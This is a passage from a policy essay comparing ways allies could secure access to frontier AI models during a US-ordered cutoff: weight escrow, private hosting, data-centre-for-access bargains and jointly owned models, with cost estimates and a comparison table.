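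The surest protection would be a treaty in which Washington agreed not to enforce an order against the escrow holder, but that seems unlikely. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argues that the United States can't promise allies never to cut them off, though it can set clear rules for doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend similar assurances between governments: published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if something goes wrong. Rules like these would have given customers some warning in June, but they would help much less against a government willing to break them.

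Even with a friendly escrow holder, the parties may disagree about whether the trigger has occurred. Washington presented the June order as a response to a security problem, not as pressure on allies. A developer might also withdraw a model because it had found a dangerous fault, and releasing it from escrow to several governments would then make matters worse. Or the developer might cut off access only partially, by slowing the service down or having the model refuse the tasks that a security agency most needs.

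The parties could avoid some of these arguments with a trigger that anyone can measure, such as seven days without access for any reason. A neutral panel could have three days to stop the handover if it found a dangerous fault in the model. If the panel said nothing, the handover would go ahead. This reverses the rule in Escrow London's template, which lets the supplier stop the handover by objecting.

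A more predictable problem is that escrowed models become outdated. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so an escrowed copy that is six months old may be no better than a model anyone can download. The developer would therefore have to deposit each new model promptly. Escode lists a missed deposit as a possible trigger for release, which would discourage developers from falling behind on deposits.

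Updates to the escrowed weights would probably stop once a cutoff began, and the ally would lose its advantage over open-weight users within months. If open-weight developers keep publishing, escrow is most useful in a cutoff lasting from a few weeks to about half a year. If they stopped, it would be useful for much longer.

The same short lead limits the harm from a theft that ends with the weights online. In the earlier illustration, publishing a capable model five months early caused about $125 million of expected harm. A 5 per cent yearly chance of theft from a single careless holder would then cause about $6 million of expected harm a year, and splitting the key among five holders with t = 3 would reduce that to about $150,000. A foreign intelligence service would more likely keep the stolen weights for itself, and it would be much harder to keep out. *Mechanisms to Verify International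 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years. It suggests keeping them in a small number of places, but every escrow adds another.

Finally, the ally might receive the weights and have too few chips to run them. Leading developers don't publish the size of their closed models, so an ally would need to learn the hardware requirements when it signed the agreement. It would also need chips outside American cloud services, already installed and tested. A group of allies could share a standby data centre, but the June order cut off every country at once, and in a repeat all the members would want the same chips at the same time. Sharing would therefore save less than it would if members lost access at different times.

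### Closed models on an ally's own machines

An ally could avoid the trigger by running the closed model in its own data centre from the start, as some of Google's Gemini customers already do. Because the ally uses the system every day, it knows that the copy works and that it has enough chips. It also has the weights before any dispute begins, at least in a form its machines can run.

Whether the supplier can take such a model back depends on details the buyer may not see. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its European Sovereign Cloud should be able to run indefinitely even if it loses its connection to the company's other systems. The Stack reports that authorised employees who live in the EU have independent access to a copy of the source code. But InfoQ (2026) reports that Sebastian Vogelsang asked whether the software relies on licences, updates or control systems that someone outside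 the EU could revoke. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI looked at "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI and found that they often change the form of a customer's dependence without ending it.

A government could answer Vogelsang's question for its own system by disconnecting it for a month and seeing what stopped working. This test would miss a licence that expires after a year, so the contract should also say that the software keeps running if the supplier is no longer allowed to renew the licence.

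The weights would be exposed to theft all year, whereas an escrow unlocks them only for tests and emergencies. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, points out that developers have good reason to worry about placing weights in poorly protected data centres, and that many countries outside the United States haven't begun to secure their data centres. Elsewhere Leicht recommends high-security domestic machines mainly for national security work. That would keep the number of sites small, but hospitals and businesses would need another fallback.

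### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht has also proposed a bargain that does not require transferring weights to the ally. A country would offer American companies cheap or guaranteed electricity for new data centres, and the companies would sign contracts to always provide the country with their best models. If a company broke its contract, the country could cut off the power, leaving an expensive data centre idle. The company would therefore have a strong reason to lobby against any US government order to cut off the country's access to its models.

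We can estimate how strong. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. If each chip could earn $3 an hour in rent, a 60-day shutdown would cost its owner:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 60 days × $3 = $432 million

That might stop a company from dropping a country for commercial reasons. But in a cutoff ordered by Washington, the company would bear the loss for a decision the government made. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June order that a government can override a developer's commercial interests.

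Leicht distinguishes three threats: a supplier may raise its prices, ration a customer's access when computing power is scarce, or cut the customer off. Escrow addresses only a cutoff, unless the parties write the other two into the trigger. A contract for guaranteed capacity works better against higher prices and rationing, which are milder but may turn out to be more common. It also keeps the developer's monitoring in place, so someone can still close a criminal's account.

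### Jointly owned models

A country that owns part of a model doesn't have to ask a supplier for permission to use it. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere train leading models together and guarantee every member access. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and others could contribute chips or data. Members would also have a say in how the model is trained and tested, which neither escrow nor private hosting offers.

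Their proposal builds on a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which judged that such countries could probably pool enough computing power to produce leading models within a few years. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power operating in the United States. They also note that data centres in different countries could train one model together, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive techniques for this at the scale of the largest models.

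Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that to compete, the members would need about $500 billion over four years and 3 million modern chips, at least six times as many chips as the EU's planned gigafactories would have in total. He thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, and expects Washington to tempt individual members away with data-centre investment or exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, each member would commit money and equipment that it could not take back if it left. Leicht writes that some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea could never work.

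At $125 billion a year, the project would cost about three thousand times as much as the $40 million fallback in the earlier example. No country would pay that only to insure against a cutoff. The project makes sense if the members also expect to earn money from the model, or believe that countries with one will have power over those without. The US government could also refuse to let the members buy American chips.

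Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests including the United States in the partnership. An American-led group of allied governments and companies would train the model. Members would then either use it through a central online service or receive the weights, which licensed organisations in each country would hold. This choice matters more than who formally owns the project. The country hosting a central service could still cut off the others. If each member had its own copy, nobody could take it back, but every licensed organisation would be another target for thieves.

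### Which threats each arrangement covers

| Arrangement | Can the supplier take the model back? | Can anyone stop a misuser? | Works best against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight escrow | It may block the handover; afterwards, only through locks in the hardware | The ally that runs the model | A cutoff of weeks to about half a year |
| Private hosting | Only through locks, expiring licences or missing updates | The ally that runs the model | A sudden cutoff, or rationing |
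| Data centres for access | Yes, at a cost | The developer | Price rises and rationing |
| Jointly owned model, central service | The host country could | The partnership | Decisions by outside companies |
| Jointly owned model, a copy for each member | No | Each member, on its own copy | A long cutoff |

Of these, private hosting is the best choice for a trusted ally that needs a leading model for a few critical services. Suppliers already sell it, and the ally can test it before a crisis. Escrow would suit a developer that won't place unlocked weights abroad in normal times, but only if the handover took only days and the ally already had chips. Neither would help much in a long dispute, because the supplier would stop sending new models. Only joint ownership could keep new models coming, but the first would take years to produce.

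These arrangements all depend on somebody's approval, so they leave out most of the world. Even ordinary online access to the most capable models is selective. According to Axios, Anthropic planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. An escrow for allies would probably start with the governments of the same few countries. Countries that Washington distrusts would not qualify, and many poorer ones could not afford the chips to run the models.

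The fuel bank nearly failed because developing countries opposed it and refused to let the IAEA even consider the proposals, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An Uncertain Future for International Fuel Banks* (2010). Holgate had already tried to reassure them that the bank would not limit anyone's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology. An AI escrow might meet the same resistance if its members had to give up building or publishing their own models.

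ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, concludes that rules and access have to come together. It proposes binding international rules only for extreme risks, such as loss of control or biological misuse. In exchange, countries without leading developers would get help adapting open models and sharing computers within their region. Because the proposal relies on open weights for models that don't pose these extreme risks, rather than on escrow, it could include countries that no supplier would trust with a closed model.

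Private citizens would still depend on their governments. Gladstein's dissident could not sign an escrow agreement, and the state that held the weights might be the one she was hiding from, so she would need a model that anyone can download.
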